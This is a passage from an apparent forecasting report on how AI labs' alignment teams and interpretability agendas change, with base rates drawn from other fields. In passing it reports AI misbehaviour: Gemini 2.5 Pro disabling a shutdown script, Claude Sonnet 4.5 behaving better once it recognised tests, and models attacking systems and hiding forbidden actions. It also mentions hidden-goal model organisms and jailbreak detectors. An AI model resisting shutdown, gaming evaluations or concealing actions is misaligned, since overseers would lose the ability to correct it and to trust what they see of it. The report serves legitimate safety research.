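All three of OpenAI's team closures between 2024 and 2026 came with a leader's resignation or change of job. But a leader's exit doesn't always lead to a closure. Safety Systems continued after Lilian Weng left and again after her successor, Johannes Heidecke, left. An exit may also be either a cause or a result of a team's decline. Leike resigned after months of struggling for compute, so his exit partly reflected a decline that had already happened. Brundage gave mainly personal and professional reasons for leaving, and OpenAI divided his team after he had decided to go.

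Superalignment's research suffered well before the team was closed. According to the sources, the team had been short of chips for at least several months and without Sutskever's direction for about six. Outsiders learned most of this only after the closure. The closures of Superalignment and Mission Alignment became public within weeks of the decision, because departing employees talk to reporters and a team's absence is easy to notice. Dropped experiments are harder to notice, and the interpretability teams took much longer to describe their changes of approach.

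A team can also keep its staff but move to a different part of the company. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. A table of team closures would not show this move.

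Counting team closures also misses the loss of individual researchers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and alignment, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, citing a "significant breach of trust". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, which OpenAI denies. Whatever the reason, OpenAI lost people with direct experience of the Hugging Face investigation without closing a team. A forecaster can catch some of these losses by listing the people named on a team's papers and checking every six months who still works there. This will also pick up ordinary turnover, so one departure should change an estimate very little.

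## Changes of method: interpretability at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

A lab can give up a research method while keeping the team, its leader and most of its staff. Google DeepMind did this with its interpretability team in 2025, and Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the following year. Both teams publicly explained why, and Google DeepMind's also published the experiments behind its decision, so outsiders know more about these changes than about most others.

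### A plan built on one method

In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team hoped that SAEs could turn any internal state of a model into a list of concepts that people could read, which would make most other interpretability work much easier.

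The team could not directly check whether SAEs did this, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses. Researchers instead judged an SAE by how accurately it rebuilt the model's activity from a small number of parts. The April 2024 update already mentioned the lack of such a list as an obstacle. The team had tried using toy models whose workings it knew, but one kind was very hard to build and another was too simple to resemble a language model.

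Neel Nanda (2025) said in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team he leads, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team was improving a score without knowing whether the score mattered.

Later work by other researchers suggests that it mattered less than people had assumed. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data out of 3,200 known features and trained four types of SAE on it. In the more realistic of two versions, the SAEs accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four types found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best found 43 per cent.

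They also trained SAEs on real language models with some components fixed at, or close to, random values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for how easily their parts could be labelled, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.69 on a test of finding known concepts, compared with 0.72. A team that chose its methods by these scores could have worked for a long time without noticing that its SAEs were finding few of the right concepts.

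### The harmful-intent experiment

Google DeepMind's team eventually shifted from evaluating how good its SAEs were to testing what they could be used for. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published results for one task, detecting that a user wants something harmful even when the prompt contains a jailbreak. They reasoned that SAEs should already be useful for an easier task like this if they were ever going to reveal something as subtle as deception.

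The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, using four jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections with two new jailbreaks, because a detector that works only on the jailbreaks used to train it is of little use. Some prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

The standard detector was a linear probe, which scores a prompt by multiplying each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight and adding up the results, plus a constant. The other detector used only a few SAE features. Smith and colleagues expected it to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

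Each detector was evaluated by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both its training prompts and similar new ones, and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set, where it put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

A detector using a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, it was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

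Another test showed that some of the performance was lost because the SAE had discarded information the probe needed. When the researchers trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity instead of on the activity itself, its score dropped by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar set, that means the probe misordered roughly 50 pairs in a thousand instead of one.

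The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated the two training sets very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference and other giveaways, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They thought they might never have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

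The result is also weak evidence of how well probes would stop real misuse. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda warned that people would find the 99.9 per cent figure more impressive than they should. Attackers had not yet had much chance to practise evading probes.

### A second study and a decision

Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". A single task might have been a poor fit for SAEs. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly.

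Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had published a much broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the month before. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They imagined a practitioner who tries several detectors on each task, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They compared a practitioner with five ordinary methods to one who also had SAE probes.

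The second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra option can lower performance when it does well on the validation set but less well on new data. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as two training examples and with very unequal numbers of yes and no answers. They also compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one after flipping up to half of the labels. On average, SAEs gave no meaningful advantage in any of these conditions. The SAE probes often did worse on eight tasks where the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for instance in language.

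The two studies are not independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But Smith and colleagues could also cite other groups' disappointing results on making models forget dangerous knowledge and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its activity). Researchers at Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, apparently because their method combined evidence from the whole prompt.

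The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research "for the moment". It kept SAEs as a tool and said it might return to the research if someone found an important and tractable problem or made significant progress on the method's main flaws. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

The same lab kept working on debate after discouraging experiments, as the comparison of agendas showed. Smith and colleagues admitted that they found it extremely hard to tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one, so they can't have dropped SAEs because they were sure the method couldn't be fixed. A better explanation is that they had a substitute. A simple, old technique that took little compute already did the job almost perfectly, while nobody had an equally simple replacement for debate. When a forecaster reads about a negative result, it is worth checking which method outperformed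 the new one.

### From a method to an approach

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team went further and gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now wanted "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem, find a measurable task that resembles it, and try the simplest method first.

The team's main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic took one prompt about being tested and one about real use, and calculated the difference in the model's activity between them. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity during the tests, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. SAEs, which the field had put a lot of work into, did no better than this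 crude subtraction.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the maths problems it had been given and be switched off. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

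The new approach will produce frequent changes, because the team tries to find out within two weeks whether a line of exploration is working and moves on if it isn't. Anyone who counts each abandoned technique as a change of method will therefore record many more changes after 2025, even though the team may be following its stated approach exactly.

### Anthropic's shift

Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar long-term aim. Lindsey describes it as fully understanding how neural networks work, which the team hoped to do by splitting models into interpretable components and studying how these interact. On O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World* in 2025, team member Emmanuel Ameisen still described the team's mandate as basically to understand how the models work.

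In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a practical goal for interpretability: by 2027, it should be able to reliably detect most problems in a model.

On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has also begun research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction, instead of always starting from the smallest components.

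Lindsey begins with what the company now needs from the team. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models were also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its predecessors. If people learn less from reading a model's text, they need ways to inspect its internal activity directly. The company also needs to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

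Amodei's goal is still open despite this change. A lab could detect most problems in a model without fully understanding it, and the team's new work on monitoring probably serves the goal better than the old agenda did. But the goal would be difficult to score because its wording does not specify how many problems count as "most" or how often a method must succeed to be reliable, and "by 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year.

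### Why the teams changed

The reasons fall into three groups, which a forecaster would look for in different places.

| Change | Negative results | Changes in the models | New demands on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | SAEs lost to simpler methods on several tasks | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Full reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach | Newer models showed behaviour worth studying, but long reasoning and use of tools defeated older techniques | The team wanted results soon, since AGI might be two to five years away |
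| Anthropic, December 2026 | Not among the reasons Lindsey puts first | Models did more of their thinking without writing it down | Investigating incidents, monitoring models and predicting the effects of training |

The explanation for the March 2025 decision has the best evidence, because outsiders can examine the experiments. The teams gave the other two explanations after they had already changed course. Google DeepMind's team wrote that its strongest argument was now the apparent success of the new approach, which the team can't have known about when it began.

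Disappointment may have influenced Anthropic too. Astral Codex Ten describes a gloomy period across the field in 2024 and 2025, when different teams got different results from mapping the same model. A team under pressure to help with urgent safety work would find it easier to leave a long-term project that was going badly.

Papers usually contain some warning of negative results, and the reports that labs publish with new models describe changes in the models. New demands are harder to foresee. For example, the security incidents of 2026 created work for Anthropic's team that no research agenda could have planned for.

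### How much warning outsiders had

For each change, the table gives a dated statement of the earlier plan and the clearest public sign that the plan was in trouble.

| Change announced | Earlier statement | Months between them | Clearest sign beforehand | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs lose priority, March 2025 | SAEs are the team's main goals, April 2024 | 11 | Kantamneni and colleagues, February 2025 | 1 |
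| Pragmatic approach, December 2025 | Mechanistic interpretability is a "big bet", August 2024 | 15 | The SAE decision, March 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic's new priorities, December 2026 | Amodei's 2027 goal, April 2025 | 19 | Google DeepMind's description of Anthropic's audits, December 2025 | 12 |

The plans seem to have lasted 11 to 19 months after these statements, but the last two intervals are overestimates because the teams announced their changes some time after they began. If each team began to change a full year before its announcement, which is consistent with both posts, the intervals shrink from 15 and 19 months to 3 and 7. A student who chose a research topic based on either statement could have found it out of date within two terms.

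Outsiders had little warning of problems with SAEs before Kantamneni's study. Kantamneni and coauthors knew of only two earlier papers that had found SAEs unhelpful on practical tasks. The more useful signal was probably that the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team coauthored the study. A researcher who publishes evidence against their team's main method has probably already begun to doubt it.

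Nanda's interview with 80,000 Hours was a plainer early sign of the December 2025 change. He said that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well" and that he had become a "big convert to probes". He had gone from expecting a low chance of enormous success to a high chance of moderate success. Wiblin, the host, gives the recording dates as 17 and 21 July 2025, so even if the interview had been published immediately, listeners would have had at most four and a half months' notice.

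In the same interview, though, Nanda praised an experiment in which teams competed to find a hidden goal that Anthropic had trained into a model. A team with SAEs won easily. Nanda now thinks SAEs are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but poor at detecting a concept researchers can already name. Someone who heard only about the competition could reasonably have expected more investment in SAEs.

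The sign of Anthropic's change was easy to miss because it appeared in a post by Google DeepMind's team. A year before Lindsey announced the Anthropic team's new priorities, the post described his group's work on audits of new Claude models as an example of pragmatic interpretability. The post didn't show how many of his colleagues were doing the same kind of work.

A reader who checks the labs' publications every six months, starting on a random day, has a one in six chance of checking during a one-month warning period. The chance rises to 75 per cent if the warning lasts four and a half months, and to 100 per cent if it lasts six months or more. These figures assume that the reader would have recognised the signs, which are much easier to pick out in hindsight.

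### What both teams kept

Six of the eight people who signed Google DeepMind's March 2025 post about SAEs also signed the December post on the pragmatic approach. The new signatories included Joshua Engels, a lead author on the 113-task study. The team believed its members' skills would carry over, especially their experience in working with a model's internal activity and testing explanations carefully. For a job seeker, learning to run good experiments on a model's internals turned out to be a safer choice than learning to train better SAEs.

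Anthropic's public description of its team hardly reflected the change. In December 2026, the company's *Research* page still described the interpretability team as studying how language models work internally "as a foundation for AI safety".

The Anthropic team also kept publishing basic research while its priorities shifted. In May 2026 Anthropic published a note on predicting which of a model's internal features will change its behaviour when researchers adjust them. A paper followed on 6 July, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the team's publications. The researchers found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and much more automatic processing underneath.

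That paper introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages many of these tables, but some are noisy enough to spoil the average. In October, Anthropic published an improved version from its fellows program, with Lindsey as a co-author. The new version sorts the model's activity into clusters, calculates a table for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings.

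A forecaster who counted such publications would have seen no break in Anthropic's basic research in 2026. The team changed how it divided its effort, but basic science remains one of its three main priorities.

### The case against the change

Critics of pragmatic interpretability think it combines the disadvantages of two kinds of research. Studying a model's internals is slow and expensive, which researchers can accept when their goal is to understand the model. Under the pragmatic approach, they must also outperform less expensive methods that don't involve studying the internals. The critics expect that only projects that improve a measurement will continue, whether or not anyone learns how the model works.

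Interpretability research can shift away from understanding without anyone deciding that it should, because a better score is easier to show to a manager than an insight with no immediate use. Some newer methods also make it easy to confuse usefulness with understanding. For example, researchers can train a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. The descriptions may be useful even though they sometimes include thoughts that the activity does not contain.

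Google DeepMind's team answers that a measurable task can test understanding. Examples include finding a hidden goal and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The team also allows research driven by curiosity, provided that researchers set a time limit and test what they find.

However, the Google DeepMind team's own account of Anthropic's work gives the critics some support. Lindsey thought measurable tasks were useful for checking a finding but not very helpful while looking for one. Researchers on one project he supervised began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a language model is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a pattern of activity that might help make models harder to jailbreak. The Google DeepMind team conceded that the project might have failed if the researchers had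 needed a measurable task from the start.

The critics also have a point about timing. The pragmatic approach favours simple methods, and the simplest is often to read what the model writes, as in the shutdown case. Lindsey is concerned that what models write is becoming less informative. If so, methods that did worse than reading the model's output in 2025 could become the only ones that work, and a team that had stopped developing them would have to catch up. Google DeepMind's team still wants better methods, but only after existing ones have failed on a task that matters.

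None of this shows that either team chose badly. After several years, the old approach had not come close to producing a complete explanation of a large model. But the critics identify a real drawback of the change, and a funder who agrees with them could now support the work the teams have left undone.

### Could more legible networks bring the old aim back?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire published an essay arguing that neural networks are far easier to understand than researchers had thought. One of his examples, described in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, was a well-known neuron that responds both to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata argued that the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables,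 but not to a snail's shell.

In 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. After studying a random sample of 500 with the help of modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer model, is about 90 per cent, although this counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately. Mowshowitz warns against treating the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures as a before-and-after comparison, because they measure different things.

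Sampling error is small. An estimate of 70 per cent from 500 neurons has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is in what counts as "one main meaning", since a broad enough description can cover almost any set of examples.

Nanda doubts that knowing what individual neurons do would give a complete picture. A neuron for pointed shapes might have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. If 30 per cent of its neurons, or about 92,000, have no single main meaning, something important could go unnoticed in them.

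The potential benefits are large. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI imagines people watching a model's internal activity as it works and turning down the parts responsible for deception. But he stresses that Cammarata may be wrong about the neurons, or may be right about them but draw the wrong conclusions.

Even if Cammarata is right, interest in SAEs is unlikely to grow, because an SAE has less to separate if most neurons already have one main meaning. The result could lead researchers back to the old aim of understanding whole networks, while making SAEs, which Google DeepMind dropped, seem even less necessary.

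A return to that aim by the end of 2027 looks unlikely at either lab. Google DeepMind's team says it will judge ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, so a higher percentage of readable neurons won't be enough. Lindsey announced Anthropic's new priorities seven weeks after Cammarata's essay. This timing is weak evidence, because the team had already been changing for a year. The demands Lindsey describes will also continue whether or not neurons are easy to read.

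The teams would have good reason to reconsider if researchers used Cammarata's approach to find a serious fault in a frontier model that nobody had found with probes or by reading the model's written reasoning. A more modest success would probably just give them another tool. Reading neurons directly is simpler than training an SAE, so it would suit the pragmatic approach.

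## Base rates from publication counts and from other fields

The labs' own record covers only nine teams, a dozen dated goals at one company, and a few publicly explained changes of method. Larger samples exist, but their cases are less similar to a lab deciding what its alignment researchers should do next. A forecaster who uses a base rate from these samples needs to know whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

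### Counting the labs' papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that the three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper if it appeared on a lab's website or if its first author belonged to the lab. They read each title and abstract, chose the category that fitted best, and used a language model as a check. Work on improving human feedback made up 39 per cent of the papers, mechanistic interpretability 24 per cent, robustness 13 per cent and safety evaluations 11 per cent. The other seven categories had 11 papers in total.

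The study pools all 31 months, so it can't show a shift on its own. Someone could repeat the count, but the smaller categories would vary by chance. Safety evaluations accounted for nine of the 80 papers. If those 80 were a random sample of the labs' work, the true share could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 per cent, so a later figure of 16 per cent would not show that the labs had changed anything.

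Two categories had no papers: multi-agent safety and control (keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned). Yet Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and had published tests of how AI agents cooperate. Delaney and colleagues' search missed such papers for reasons such as a first author who worked elsewhere or a title without the right keywords. They also corrected their first version after faulty code left out relevant papers. They expected labs to keep some robustness research private, because publishing a defence can help attackers get round it.

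Delaney and colleagues also predicted which categories of research would grow over the next few years, based on how much each would help a lab's reputation, its dealings with regulators and its products. Enough time has passed to grade five of these predictions roughly.

They expected more work on control, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams for it by 2025. They also expected more safety research done with AI's help, and all three labs now do some. They expected little work on multi-agent safety, which is the subject of one of Anthropic's 19 articles from the first seven months of 2026. They also expected little work on fundamentally different, safer designs for AI, which the labs' recent plans don't appear to include.

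Delaney and colleagues were wrong about research with model organisms (deliberately misaligned models). They thought such work would stay unattractive because it could alarm the public and create evidence against the company in court, though they allowed that Anthropic, which had pioneered it, might continue. Anthropic released 56 such models in March 2026, and OpenAI has published research on how training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave generally. The forecast was based on corporate incentives and deliberately left out what employees and leaders care about. Four correct predictions out of five is a fair score, but three others, on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model), are hard to grade because nobody has repeated the publication count with the same categories.

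*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger sample. The team started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and had the model assign each to one of eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions by their share of its authors.

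The companies' research had moved towards alignment and pre-release testing, while work on ethics and bias had become mainly a university subject. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion or medical use. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the view that the danger lies in the model itself.

Their sample is large only when the companies are combined. With credit for joint papers divided, OpenAI had 64 papers on generative AI of any kind and Anthropic had 62, or about one a month each. Google DeepMind had 969, nearly two-thirds of the five companies' total, so a trend in "corporate research" may be mostly a trend at Google. The researchers included posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but relied on a database of papers for Google DeepMind, so they would probably have missed the post in which its interpretability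 team lowered the priority of SAEs. That post is more useful to a forecaster than most papers are.

When a lab publishes a smaller share of its research, it can look as if its priorities have changed. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that institutions published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind, which may have been withholding research from competitors. Suppose a team writes 20 papers a year on one topic but publishes 80 per cent of them in the first year and 40 per cent in the second. Outsiders see 16 papers and then 8, and may conclude that the team has halved its effort.

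### Shares, keywords and delay

The swings are larger across the whole field. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025. The combined share of robustness, defences, control of capabilities and threat modelling rose from 18 to 60 per cent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how it should reason, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent, equivalent to roughly halving every year.

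A topic's share of safety papers can fall even if nobody stops working on it. If the number of safety papers had grown from 50 to 500 over those five years, interpretability would have gone from 28 papers to about 160 while its share shrank. Some years had fewer than 50 papers, so their shares are unstable. Theorists also often post their work on forums instead of submitting it to conferences. The 2025 *Shallow review*, which searched those forums, still found ten outputs on agent foundations.

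Counting words is riskier than counting papers, because a word can have more than one meaning. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks nine keywords through 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025. In the publications, "policy" peaks between 2017 and 2019, "safety" and "risk" become prominent by the early 2020s, and "alignment" comes later. Part of the early peak may come from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. OpenAI did a great deal of reinforcement learning in those years, so the counts may overstate any shift in its interest from governance to alignment.

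Publication counts usually understate changes in priorities and show them late, because papers begun under the old priorities keep coming out after the change. Strauss and colleagues found hardly any company research on the safety of AI agents in the data to March 2025. By July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team had made agent control one of its main areas. A forecaster can use counts to see which way the field is moving, but none of these studies gives the probability that a particular lab will drop a particular line of work.

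### A yearly census of agendas

The *Shallow Review*, a project of Arb Research, is closer to what a forecaster needs, because it lists research agendas by name and has come out every year since 2023. A forecaster could compare two editions and count the agendas missing from the later one.

In the 2023 edition of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, Gavin wrote that the field's live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. If that meant that nine in ten had disappeared, the yearly loss rate would be 1 − 0.1^(1/5), or 37 per cent. That rate is hard to reconcile with the labs' own agendas, where 18 of 20 research directions survived in some form. The most likely explanation is that an "agenda" in the review is often one small group's programme, which is much narrower than a direction such as interpretability.

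*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* has seven entries for particular teams or lines of work at the three labs, not counting its entries for whole companies and for OpenAI's board-level safety committee. The table shows what became of each one in the next edition, which covers the year to 30 November 2025.

| Entry in 2024 | In the 2025 edition | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated alignment research | "No named successor" to Superalignment | That team closed in May 2024, before the 2024 edition |
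| OpenAI: Safety Systems | Listed, with six subgroups | Continued |
| OpenAI: Alignment Science | Listed as "Alignment" | Probably a shorter name |
| OpenAI: Mission Alignment | Not listed | Still existed; closed in early 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: amplified oversight | Listed | Continued |
| Google DeepMind: causal incentives | Listed | Continued |
| Anthropic: oversight work led by Bowman and Perez | Alignment evaluations under Bowman, control under Perez | Split, or described in more detail |

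Two of the seven entries are missing from the later edition, an apparent loss of 29 per cent in a year. But neither team closed between the two editions, so there were no closures in that interval. Seven cases are too few to show that the true rate is low. Even if each entry had a 35 per cent chance of ending within the year, all seven would survive about one time in twenty.

New entries are just as hard to count, because a change in format can add entries for existing teams. For the 2025 edition, the reviewers added a section on labs that lists each company's teams. It names 13 safety teams at Anthropic, most of which had no entry of their own in 2024. The 13 include the interpretability team, which was not new.

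The list can make a continuing agenda look as if it has ended or just begun. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* at first omitted an agenda from outside the labs that had been listed in 2023 as "Social-instinct AGI". The reviewers restored the section after the researcher pursuing it left a comment. In 2025 the same agenda was listed as "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with much the same description. Anyone tracking agendas by title would have recorded two endings and two starts, although the work continued throughout.

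The reviewers' *Methodology* page explains that in 2025 they reorganised the top level of the list, split and merged many agendas, and grouped work less by who leads it and more by the type of solution. The number of links rose from about 300 to about 800. The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have brought the total to only about 360, so most of the increase came from searching harder. The list also contained errors. In a comment under *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the three papers in the company's entry had invented titles, although the links were correct.

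Some of the disappearances are real. Conjecture, a start-up, had an entry for its "cognitive software" in 2024 but in 2025 was on a list of organisations with no public output that year. The "graveyard" of inactive work includes half of FAIR, one of Meta's AI research labs.

Even a correct entry can lag behind a lab's decision. The 2025 edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts 44 outputs under "sparse coding", the family of methods that includes SAEs, in the year when Google DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from them. A new entry, *Pragmatic interpretability*, has three outputs and an estimated 30 to 60 full-time staff. One of the three, Anthropic's study of finding hidden objectives in models, was finished before Google DeepMind's team named the approach. The entry therefore combines a real change of direction with older work under a new label.

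For these reasons, the raw turnover between editions is too high and should not go into a forecast until somebody has checked each missing entry against the lab's own pages. The reviewers' commentary may be more useful than their categories. They noticed a turn towards control in 2023, before Delaney and colleagues could find any lab papers on it. One reviewer has suggested updating the list continuously, which would make changes easier to date if the old versions stayed online.

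### Alignment organisations outside the labs

Non-profits that work only on alignment often date their changes of strategy and explain them at length. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is older than any of the three labs, published a research agenda on agent foundations in 2014. It began some new lines of research in 2017 and announced them in November 2018. In December 2020 it reported that these had made too little progress and that it was looking for a new strategy. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Delaney and colleagues note that by then it had become pessimistic about agent foundations producing significant results in time.

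MIRI made three major changes in about nine years, which corresponds to a 28 per cent chance of at least one in any given year. That figure is probably too high for a lab. MIRI is a memorable example because it changed so much, and a forecaster who starts from famous pivots will overlook the organisations that kept their agendas. MIRI was also small and had no product, so when its leaders stopped believing in an idea, most of the organisation had to change projects. A lab can move ten people from one method to another and keep its agenda. However, the labs' interpretability teams also described their changes long after they began, as MIRI did in November 2018 with a change that began in 2017.

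The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to find mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, and to use them to predict how the network will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, from mid-2026, ARC's returning executive director keeps this agenda and plans to hire quickly. He gives the agenda only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete, and he sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He argues that those methods would probably fail together, so somebody should be preparing a different one.

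MIRI and ARC both expected powerful AI soon, but MIRI concluded that it had no time left for theory, while ARC saw theory as the best available insurance. A forecaster should therefore hesitate to infer that a lab with short timelines will abandon long-term research, even though Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave short timelines as a reason for abandoning such research.

ARC's director thinks that if its bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months, which gives outsiders a forecast to check. An agenda that can fail visibly is more likely to end on a known date than one that can be reinterpreted indefinitely, but few labs describe their agendas in a way that would make failure visible.

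### How often scientists change topic

Studies of ordinary scientists have far larger samples. *Quantifying patterns of research-interest evolution* (Jia, Wang and Szymanski, 2017) compared the subject codes on individual physicists' early and late papers. The number of physicists fell exponentially as the size of the change in subject increased, and people tended to move to subjects close to those they already knew.

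Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, identified topics from citations rather than subject codes. They linked two papers by the same scientist if both cited some of the same work, and treated each dense cluster of linked papers as a topic. They then measured how often a scientist's next paper belonged to a different cluster from the last. Scientists now switch topics more often than earlier generations did, and those who switch more tend to receive fewer citations per paper at every career stage.

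In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) used about 26 million papers to study what happens to the impact of researchers' work when they move into new areas. They measured the size of a move by how much the journals a paper cites differ from those its author cited before. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4 per cent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work and 2.2 per cent of those furthest from it. People who make large moves may differ from those who don't, but the penalty also appeared when an outside shock such as COVID-19 pushed researchers into new areas.

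These findings are more useful for predicting which topic a lab will move to than whether it will move at all. Like other scientists, lab researchers have a limited range of skills, so their next topic will probably be close to the last one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team fits this pattern, since it gave up SAEs for simpler ways of studying the same internal activity. But the rate at which academics switch topics is likely too low an estimate of how often labs change priorities. Academics choose most of their own subjects, and a bad move hurts their own careers. A company can reassign a whole team in a week and may not care whether its next papers are widely cited.

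### Cancelled drugs and a semiconductor roadmap

Drug development probably has the best records of stopped research projects of any industry. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (Hay, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) tracked more than 7,000 pairings of a drug with a disease through clinical trials between 2003 and 2011. About 65 per cent passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Of those that entered phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 32 per cent went on to phase 3. The overall success rate from phase 1 to approval in the United States was about one in ten.

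A drug paired with one disease resembles a method, and the effort to treat that disease resembles a research direction. A company that cancels a cancer drug usually keeps looking for cancer drugs. If phase 2 takes two and a half years, a round figure chosen for illustration, a 32 per cent survival rate means that 36 per cent of projects stop each year. In the comparison of the labs' agendas, 7 of 15 methods were still visible in some form after at least two years, which implies a loss of at most 32 per cent a year. The two rates are surprisingly close for such different kinds of research.

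The two rates may be close by accident. Drug companies must run expensive trials whose results are hard to dispute, and regulators decide what counts as success. An alignment team can continue a struggling method for years because nobody has agreed what counts as failure. This should make drug projects stop more often than alignment methods. But a drug company has a patent to exploit and has often spent years reaching phase 2, whereas an alignment team can drop a method after a bad month. For a research direction or a whole team, the drug rate is clearly too high.

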